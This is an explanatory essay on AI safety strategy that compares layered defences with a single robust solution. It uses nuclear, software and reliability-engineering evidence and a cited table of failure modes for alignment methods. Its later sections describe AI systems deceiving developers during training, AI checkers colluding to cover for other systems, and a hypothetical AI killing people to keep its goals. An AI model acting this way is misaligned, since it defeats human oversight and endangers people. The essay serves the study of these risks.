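# Defence in depth or a single robust solution in AI safety strategy

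## What is the choice between layered safety and a single robust solution?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes research on how to train these systems, the engineering of controls around them, and the rules under which companies build and release them. The people who plan this work disagree about where to put their effort. Some favour combining many imperfect measures, or layers, so that one catches what another misses. Engineers in older industries call this defence in depth. Others favour a single robust solution, one method dependable enough to keep the risk negligible by itself.

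### The risk in question

Most failures of AI systems are small. For example, a chatbot might invent a court case, and the developer corrects the fault after a user complains. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm too large to correct afterwards, such as the death of a great many people or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. A summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists them as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects on such things as jobs and human autonomy. The choice between layers and a single solution mostly concerns malicious use and malfunctions.

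Malicious use, or misuse, means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by having it write attack software or help design a pathogen. The system may work just as that person wants. Misalignment is a problem with the system itself. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend; a misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps without anybody noticing. The extreme case is loss of control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes this in its account of the 2026 edition as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to check what such a system does or to stop it.

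Misuse and misalignment require partly different protections. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens hinders someone who wants to use them as a weapon, but it does little about a system that pursues its own aims. And a system that followed its user's wishes perfectly would be more useful to a user who meant harm.

Because nobody can undo a catastrophe, the standard of safety is very high. Negligible risk means a probability of catastrophe so low that it stays small when added up over every system built and every year of use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advanced system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Over fifty years, the chance that it causes one is about 5 per cent. With ten such systems whose chances of failure are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in that time is about 39 per cent.

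### From trenches to Swiss cheese

Defence in depth means protecting against a harm with several measures, so that the protection holds even if some of them fail. The idea comes from the military. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an old way of delaying an opponent with several lines of defence instead of a single strong one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *Defense in Depth*, by its historian Thomas Wellock, begins with the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of linked trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough at the front.

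Nuclear engineers borrowed the imagery of defense in depth before the term itself. During the Second World War, those responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, set up "lines of defense" against an explosive release of radiation, including trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a backup to the backup shutdown system. This "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The earliest use of the phrase "defense in depth" that Wellock finds is from 1958, for plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. Its meaning never quite settled. Drouin and colleagues reviewed official documents dating back to the 1950s and found that authors had used the concept in whatever way suited each document.

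*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out a more systematic version. It arranges protection in five levels, each designed to act if the one before it fails. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch deviations. Engineered safety systems handle the accidents the designers foresaw, accident management limits worse ones, and off-site emergency response protects the public if radioactive material escapes. Prevention has priority because a plant generally performs worse, and less predictably, once it has left its normal state.

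Layered safety depends on the layers being independent of one another. A fire or flood can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. When several layers fail at once for the same reason, it is called a common-cause failure. Designers guard against this by keeping backup equipment physically apart, and by using different kinds of equipment so that one design error cannot disable everything.

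The best-known picture of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace its origins in *Good and bad reasons*. In 1987, while Reason was struggling with a book on human error, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes, which stood for the parts of an organisation, from senior managers down to its technical defences. Reason added the holes. Many of them represented what he called latent conditions, weaknesses that a decision about training or maintenance could create long before any accident. Rob Lee suggested the image of cheese in the early 1990s, and in 2000 Reason published a simplified version in the *British Medical Journal* for medical readers less familiar with the study of human error than people in aviation or nuclear power.

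In this Swiss cheese model, every safety measure is a slice with holes, and a hazard causes harm only when the holes in all the slices line up. Critics find the model simplistic and too general, though Larouzee and Le Coze defend it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version for medicine in which the holes open and close at random, and which draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. The assumption of randomness matters for AI because it fits hospital errors better than it fits an opponent, human or artificial, who looks for the holes.

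AI developers have adopted both the term and the picture. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, to limit the damage if one fails. Examples in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* include training a model to refuse harmful prompts, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking it after release. Other possible layers include an emergency plan and a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment meant to keep a system from reaching the outside world.

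### The single robust solution

For a long time, alignment researchers often spoke of *the* alignment problem and looked for *the* solution to it. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) call this the "unitary model of AI safety", the attempt to achieve safety by finding one extremely dependable technique. Candidates would include a mathematical proof of safe behaviour or a system without any goals of its own.

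Dung and Mai reject the unitary model. They hold that every technique has failure modes, conditions under which it has a real chance of not working, and they doubt that any single technique can give the level of protection that catastrophic risks demand. But according to the law blog Inside Privacy, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely either. That finding concerns reliability failures, such as false information and flawed code, which are on the whole much milder than a catastrophe.

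People who argue for one strong measure usually start from the strength of the opponent. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) points out that no quantity of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software would keep out a state's hackers, who can exploit flaws unknown to the defenders. One highly secure layer would be better. Chris Leong commented under the post that a line of six children in front of a tank is not defence in depth.

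A related disagreement is about how to show that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a superintelligence, OscarD would far prefer one strong, fairly simple argument that is easy to check at every step to many independent but fuzzier ones. OscarD also concedes that such arguments are hard to find and that any of them may have an unforeseen flaw in its method.

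Both approaches impose a safety tax, which is the money, time or performance given up to make a system safe. If the tax is too high, developers will not accept it. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule to build only AI of the 2010 level. Systems of that level cannot cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the rule because more capable systems are so valuable. A robust solution that made systems much weaker could also go unused, as could a stack of layers that delayed every action for review.

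### How many layers, and how strong

The debate often conflates how many layers stand between a system and a catastrophe with how strong each layer is. These are separate questions, since a developer can have several strong layers or only one weak one. The IAEA's advisers distinguish them when they refer to the "number and strength of lines of defence" that a reactor needs. Drouin and colleagues change both at once in an example about ships. They write that a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all its engines than a ship with one, however much effort goes into making that one reliable. This is true if effort soon meets a limit on how reliable an engine can become, and if the four engines do not share a fault. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether AI safety methods have a similar limit and similar shared faults.

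Writers also differ on how strong a measure must be to count as a layer. Dung and Mai describe stacking techniques that are each meant to be sufficient for safety. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, requires only that each layer reduce the chance of catastrophe. An alarm would meet that looser standard, even though it can't stop an attacker by itself. OscarD considers such layers useful because they can delay an adversary or warn of an attack, which gives the other defences more time.

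A commenter on the post, zeshen, doubted that there was a choice to make. zeshen wrote that people in safety engineering never talk about defence in depth as a trade-off between many layers with many holes and one layer with few. The Swiss cheese model illustrates that barriers are often less than fully effective, so even someone with a great barrier should have more than one. On this view, extra barriers are good, but having them does not justify making any of them weak. OscarD replied that resources are limited. Many very strong layers would be ideal, but they may take more resources than are available, and then one has to choose between investing more in a few layers and less in each of many.

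Nuclear practice supports zeshen on one point. The IAEA's advisers do not let an operator keep a plant running without one element of its defences just because the others are in place, and they do not accept accident management as an excuse for deficient design. But they do accept a trade-off between the number of independent levels of defence and the reliability of each component, even if engineers seldom describe defence in depth that way. They write that a plant's components need only moderate reliability if it has several independent levels. If the levels are fewer, or depend on one another, the components must meet a stricter requirement, and past experience offers little data to show that they meet it. For some events, independent levels are not feasible. The advisers give the example of a reactor's pressure vessel failing suddenly, where the precautions are the choice of materials,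 extra safety margins and regular inspection of the vessel.

How much the choice between layers and a single solution matters in AI safety depends on whether the layers compete for the same resources. As OscarD notes, computing power, political influence, talent and money are different resources, and working on many layers allows more of them to be useful. For example, an official who plans for emergencies does not take a mathematician away from a proof. The best choice also depends on the amount of resources available. A thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less deterrence than a tenth, and such diminishing returns are a reason to spread a large budget across layers, but a funder with only one researcher to assign may do better to keep that person on one layer. Each added layer also interacts with the others and makes the whole system harder to think through, so mistakes can slip into the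 safety case.

### Timelines and pace

Time is also limited, and nobody knows how much there is. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given capability. Pace is how fast capability rises, and whether it rises gradually or in jumps. Timelines don't determine pace: very powerful AI might be decades off and then appear within months, or it might arrive soon by many small steps. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report leaves open whether progress towards 2030 will slow, plateau or accelerate.

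Much of the dispute depends on assumptions about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. Finding a robust solution may take many years, and the solution is most useful if it arrives before the systems it is meant for. Developers can install some layers now, but those layers may later have to work against systems much stronger than any their designers tested. The faster AI improves, the less time people have to repair a layer that has begun to fail. The IAEA's advisers observe that most faults in a reactor grow into severe accidents relatively slowly, and that staff can in principle find the problem and restore the failed safety functions. With AI, there may not be time to do that. Dung and Mai count very rapid or sudden gains in capability among the failure modes that several alignment techniques share. Some of these techniques use one generation of AI to supervise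 the training of the next, and after a large jump in capability the supervisor could be too weak to judge the new system's behaviour. People who expect such a jump have reason to distrust weak layers, and if they also expect powerful AI within a few years, as they may well do, they have reason to doubt that a long search for a robust solution will finish in time.

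## How much safety do several imperfect layers add?

If nobody can be sure of finding a robust solution in time, the alternative is to combine imperfect measures. In principle, ten poor measures can protect far better than one good one. Whether they do in practice depends mostly on how often they fail together, which engineers in other industries have studied for decades.

### The case for layers

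The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for layers in 2023 by comparing alignment with bridge-building. Engineers give a bridge large safety margins and redundant supports so that it stays up when some parts fail, rather than trying to make it indestructible. Millidge expects AI safety to work similarly, with training methods that make a system less inclined to do harm, limits on its capabilities, and containment such as sandboxes and automatic shutdowns. Even a method with a known weakness is useful if other methods keep the system out of situations where that weakness matters.

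Layers also make sense because work on any one measure brings diminishing returns, and because even a weak measure may delay an attack or give warning of it.

Different threats need different defences, in AI as in other fields. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but screening offers no protection against a virus that jumps from animals to people.

Layers also help protect against mistakes nobody has noticed. Programmers may miss a flaw even after checking their code thoroughly. Even a correct mathematical proof that the code is secure does not stop an attacker from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

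### The product rule

Suppose that harm occurs only if every layer fails, and that each layer fails with probability p. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that knowing one layer has failed gives no information about the others. Then the probability that all n layers fail is

P = pⁿ

Dung and Mai use this rule to compare one technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the ten are independent, the probability that they all fail together is one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than the single technique's failure rate. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 10 per cent, and the single technique is better. The two results differ by a factor of a billion, so counting layers is of little use without knowing how their failures are related.

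Layers usually differ in strength. If they fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure rates. For example, if three such layers fail 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the time, they all fail together with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Halving any one of these rates halves the result to 0.00025, whether the weakest layer improves from 50 to 25 per cent or the strongest from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The best layer to work on is therefore the one whose failure rate is easiest to halve, which may not be the weakest.

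Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this reasoning to risks that could kill everyone. They group the defences into three broad layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience allows enough people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. They write the probability that a given risk leads to extinction as

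p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe at all, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

The halving rule can show where not to spend money. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food supplies afterwards. When each layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, diminishing returns favour investing in all three, provided the budget is fairly large.

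One example Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify is an AI system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system would weaken all three layers of defence. Its developers would not have foreseen the harm, so they would have done little to prevent it. The damage would grow in a few large steps, leaving few chances to respond. The system could also anticipate the survivors' plans, which would make resilience less dependable.

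In their formula, g and e are conditional probabilities. For instance, g is the chance that the response fails when prevention has already failed. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the layers are independent. The error comes from measuring each layer on its own and multiplying those figures. For example, a monitor might catch 90 per cent of the harmful actions in a standard test. In use, it faces the harmful actions that safety training failed to prevent, which may be unusually hard to spot. If the monitor catches only half of them, its failure rate as a second layer is five times its failure rate in the test.

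Dependence between layers can also help. If the first layer sets off an alarm when it fails, people can watch the system more closely or shut it down, which makes the second layer less likely to fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their calculation, but they mention both harmful and helpful examples. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow down research on a treatment, and they might also happen to hinder a terrorist.

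### When layers share a cause of failure

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much common-cause failure reduces the value of backups. Each layer still fails with probability p, but a fraction β of its failures come from a shared cause that disables every layer at once, such as a flood. The remaining failures each affect only one layer and are independent of one another.

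There are then two ways for all n layers to fail. The shared cause may occur, which has probability βp. Or each layer may fail for its own reason. For one layer the probability of that is (1 − β)p, so for all of them it is ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The sum slightly overstates the risk, because it double-counts the small chance that both happen at once. The table uses invented numbers, in which each layer fails 10 per cent of the time (p = 0.1) and a tenth of its failures have the shared cause (β = 0.1).

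| Number of layers | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01 |

The second layer is still very useful. The third adds less, and later layers add almost nothing, because the term βp does not depend on the number of layers. Ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time are no better than one layer that fails 1 per cent of the time.

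The halving rule also stops working near this floor. With three layers, halving the rate at which one of them fails for its own reasons lowers the total only from 0.0107 to 0.0104, and adding a fourth layer lowers it to 0.0101. Separating the existing layers from one another enough to halve β lowers it to 0.0059, a much larger reduction than either.

The model is crude. A real shared cause might disable three layers out of five, and new kinds of safety measure have no record of failures from which to estimate β. Shared causes can also be hard to see in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the one where the planes collided, and the congestion removed a Safeguard by preventing planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. As a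 simpler example, they warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Layers can fail together even if they share no components and no single event disables them all. This can happen simply because they all face the same problem, which may be harder than people think.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80 per cent chance of an easy world, where advanced AI systems respond well to safety measures and each of five layers fails 10 per cent of the time. There is a 20 per cent chance of a hard world, where each layer fails 90 per cent of the time. In either world, the layers fail independently of one another.

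On average, each layer fails with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Someone who treated the layers as independent would calculate 0.26⁵, which is about 0.0012. To get the true figure, one has to work out each world separately and then take the average:

P = 0.8 × 0.1⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.118

The true risk is about a hundred times the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the hard world. Doubling the number of layers to ten lowers the true risk only to about 0.07. A developer who had tested the layers only under easy conditions would see each one fail 10 per cent of the time and estimate a joint failure rate of 0.00001, less than a ten-thousandth of the true figure.

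In this example, seeing one layer fail should change the estimate a great deal. It raises the probability of the hard world from 20 to 69 per cent, and the probability that the next layer also fails from 26 to 65 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake for a developer to take comfort in the four layers that remain.

The example also supports Dung and Mai's recommendation that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of the others, even if it is less reliable. Suppose the developer can add a sixth layer. Another layer of the same kind, which fails 26 per cent of the time on average, would lower the risk from 11.8 to 10.6 per cent. A layer that fails half the time in both worlds would lower it to 5.9 per cent. Although this layer is much less reliable on average, it lowers the risk more because it still works half the time in the world where the others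 rarely work.

### Evidence from independently written programs

Researchers can test whether separate layers fail independently, at least for software. Backups work well against physical wear because two identical pumps seldom wear out on the same day. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, this does not directly apply to software, where the faults are in the design. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so it gives no protection against them. N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this problem. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system adopts the answer that most of them give. A stack of safety layers needs only one working layer rather than a majority, but it depends on the same assumption that people who work separately make different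 mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran every version on a million more random cases and compared the results with those from a reference program that they had good reason to trust.

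Each of the 27 programs gave correct results in more than 99 per cent of the cases, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Using two universities did not prevent shared failures, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both.

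The students made similar mistakes because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. This is a small-scale example of the hidden-difficulty problem, except that the difficulty lay in the inputs rather than in the world. For example, the program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about the 180 degrees. The specification did not cause the mistakes. Inexperience alone did not explain them either, since the student with the most experience of such software, who had worked at two major laboratories, made several of the same mistakes as others.

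Knight and Leveson had tested one application, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

Two studies from 2026 repeat the test with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which are systems that write and correct programs with little supervision. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, and 48 passed the same kind of entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the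 faulty programs contained the same geometrical error about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures dropped from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Part of that improvement comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting removed the failures that were unique to one program and left the ones that several programs shared, much as the beta-factor model predicts.

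Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write solutions to a wider range of programming problems, 224 in all. A majority vote among three versions delivered 43 per cent of the benefit expected if versions failed independently, and a vote among five delivered 44 per cent. The figure fell below 30 per cent when all the versions came from the same model. With five versions, the share of problems solved correctly rose from 88 to 91 per cent. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

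In these experiments, redundancy helped even though the failures were correlated, but well short of what the product rule predicts. For an ordinary product, half of the predicted benefit may be worth having. The shortfall matters more when the aim is negligible risk, because the whole argument may then rest on multiplying small probabilities.

When the required reliability is extreme, testing can't settle whether the layers fail independently either. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA Langley Research Center paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence. In the ten-layer example, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the layers fail together no more than once in ten billion times would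 take about thirty billion realistic tests without a single joint failure.

### Fukushima and the rule of independence

Physical backups can also share a weakness. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off external power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The first defences worked. According to the *1.1 Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, the three running reactors shut down automatically, emergency diesel generators started, and the cooling system kept the reactors cool.

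The tsunami reached the plant about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded pumps, switchboards, batteries and generators. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later concluded that the flooding had caused one of Unit 1's emergency power systems to fail. Units 1 to 4 lost generator power and, sooner or later, battery power, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*. Without power, the operators could not keep the reactors cool.

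The earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi's external power supply, and the tsunami it caused then disabled nearly all of the plant's backups. Multiplying the chance of losing external power by the chance that a generator fails to start would have missed this danger, because the same event caused both failures. More generators in the flooded area would not have helped. Unit 5 survived because its operators could draw power from a generator at Unit 6 that still worked. The tsunami also hit the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, where workers shut the reactors down safely after changing power cables and fitting new pump motors, some of them flown in by helicopter.

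The chemical industry addresses this concern through layers of protection analysis, which engineers developed in the 1990s. The method examines one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck valve that could burst a tank. The analyst multiplies the estimated frequency of the cause by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. A layer counts only if it is independent of the others and somebody can check that it works.

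Suppose the valve sticks once every ten years. An alarm with an operator fails to stop the accident 10 per cent of the time, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the tank bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. But if both rely on the same pressure sensor, the analyst cannot count them as two layers. Counting only the shutdown gives once in 1,000 years, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable or whether it needs another independent layer.

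The same rule would be hard to apply to AI. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous prompt today, but any figure for how well it would work on a far more capable system is a guess. An AI system or a human attacker might also search for weak points in the safeguards, a problem the chemical industry doesn't face when it contains pressure in a tank.

### How an extra layer can do harm

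The sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan argue that an extra layer can make a system more dangerous, whereas in the calculations so far it is at worst useless.

Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that in some technologies, the parts interact in ways that nobody expects, and a fault in one part spreads to others before the operators understand what is happening. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because they will happen sooner or later. A backup adds more parts and more interactions, so engineers who try to guard against the failure of single components may make the whole plant harder to understand.

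In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan considered the calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argued that more guards could mean less security. One of his three reasons is common-mode error, in which an added component creates a way for the whole system to fail. For example, a guard who secretly works for terrorists might be able to defeat the other guards. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for terrorists (an invented figure), a force of ten has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one who does, and a force of fifty has a chance of almost 5 per cent.

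The second reason is social shirking, in which people take less care because they assume somebody else will catch the problem. A reviewer who knows two colleagues will read the same safety report may skim it. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected may take more risks, such as running a plant faster. In AI, a layer that halves the chance of a catastrophe per use brings no benefit if the developer feels safe enough to allow twice as many uses.

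It is less clear how often these effects outweigh the benefits. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn reports some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that harmful side effects occurred at some American nuclear plants when the regulator ordered more security after the 2001 attacks. But he adds that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and he notes that Sagan accepts this.

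Research on high-reliability organisations is more optimistic. It studies groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, that operate dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. According to the summary in *High reliability organizations* (2019), redundancy helps make them reliable, provided that the separate channels of communication and decision-making are independent. These organisations also train constantly, study past accidents and near misses, let the people closest to a danger act on it without waiting for permission, and have leaders who put safety first. If this account is right, shirking and overconfidence are management faults that a good organisation can correct, so they are not a reason to do without backups.

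Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military had controlled its weapons less successfully than people knew at the time, but more successfully than anyone should have expected. He attributes the problems to the limits of what any organisation can do, not to incompetence. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the lessons of high-reliability research carry over well to complex, high-risk systems. One reason to doubt that they carry over well to AI is that a carrier crew can practise much the same landing thousands of times and learn from each near miss, while an AI developer may replace its system with a more capable one before learning how the old one fails.

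## Do today's AI safety methods fail for the same reasons?

Layers protect well only if they rarely fail together, and AI developers have little operating history to show how often theirs do. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) recommends defence in depth, using measures whose failures are uncorrelated. But it warns that such measures may be hard to find, because many of the problems it identifies in this widely used training method also occur with other methods.

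Dung and Mai worked out which of seven failure modes affect each of seven AI safety methods. As far as they knew, nobody had made a dedicated study of whether such methods fail for the same reasons.

### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system does some or all of the judging, following a set of written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system with imperfect guidance, in the hope that the system will learn to perform better than the supervisor.

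Two more methods are meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems. Training then teaches a stronger system to do what they did together, and that system helps with the next round.

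The last two methods work differently. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behaviour. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

The failure modes are general conditions, each of which could defeat several methods at once:

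- Developers may be unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax, so they don't use the method.
- AI capabilities may become extreme, or rise in sudden jumps.
- Systems may become deceptive early in training and pretend to share their developers' goals.
- AI systems may collude, so that a system meant to check another one covers for it.
- Emergent misalignment may occur, in which training on one narrow task causes bad behaviour in many other areas. In the best-known experiment, the narrow task was writing insecure code.
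- Evaluating work on a task may not be much easier than doing the task.
- Systems may generalise dangerously from their safety training, behaving well in situations like those in training and badly in new ones.

The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Yes" means that the method suffers from the failure mode.

| Method | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
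|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
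| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Cheap methods fail together

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes. They differ only in that human feedback is safe from collusion, because it involves no second AI system. A company that used all three would nominally have three layers of defence, but all three could fail if its systems learned to deceive early in training.

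Safety methods that depend on evaluation can fail for the same reason. Suppose people want to reward a system for making true statements. Once it makes claims they cannot check, they can reward only what looks true to them. Replacing the people with an AI evaluator may postpone the problem, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the evaluator is much weaker than the system it judges.

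Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but both have serious drawbacks. Dung and Mai expect that a Scientist AI would be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have strong reasons to use something else. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way.

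Debate and representation engineering require fewer resources, and they share only one failure mode. Mathematical results suggest that under idealised conditions the honest side can win a debate, which would help expose a deceptive system. Representation engineering is weak against deception because developers apply it after a system has acquired its capabilities, when a deceptive system may be able to trick them. But debate needs a human judge who can follow an argument between two superhuman debaters, and Dung and Mai compare that judge to a gorilla listening to two people. Representation engineering doesn't need such a judge.

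Debate and training on internal representations share the failure mode of dangerous generalisation. A system that learned honesty in debates might not be honest elsewhere, and training a system on its internal representations might teach it to hide deception better. Six of the seven methods have this weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, which does not rely on alignment training because it is meant to have no goals that could be misaligned.

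Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair of methods in the table with no failure mode in common, even counting the unclear entries. But Dung and Mai say it will take substantial research to learn whether Scientist AI can be combined with methods designed for ordinary models.

### How far to trust the table

Some entries in Dung and Mai's table conflict with their text. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark the method as suffering from neither. For Scientist AI, they count extreme capability as a failure mode in the text, since even a system without goals might manipulate people or help someone who wants to misuse it, but they mark this as unclear in the table. Both discrepancies appear in the October 2025 preprint and in the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the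 International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference.

These discrepancies affect one of the paper's conclusions. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four, only one fewer than human feedback, which needs far fewer resources. Scientist AI would have two, with collusion still unclear, making it no better than representation engineering. The finding about the three methods that need few resources does not depend on the disputed entries.

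Even a consistent table would be only a rough guide. Its entries are based on argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. "Yes" means only that a method has a real chance of failing under that condition, so a method with five unlikely failure modes may be safer than a method with a single likely one. The columns also overlap, so a count of a method's failure modes may include the same danger twice. For example, a system that behaves well in training and badly after release could count as early deception or dangerous generalisation.

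The study also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance. Dung and Mai think these are promising additions because they differ so much from the methods in the table. A sandbox, for instance, does not depend on a model generalising well from its training. An AI company's full set of layers may therefore be more varied than the methods in the table. But a monitor is often a language model, like the evaluator in AI feedback. Whether such layers are independent depends partly on whether different models make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

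### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent at random.

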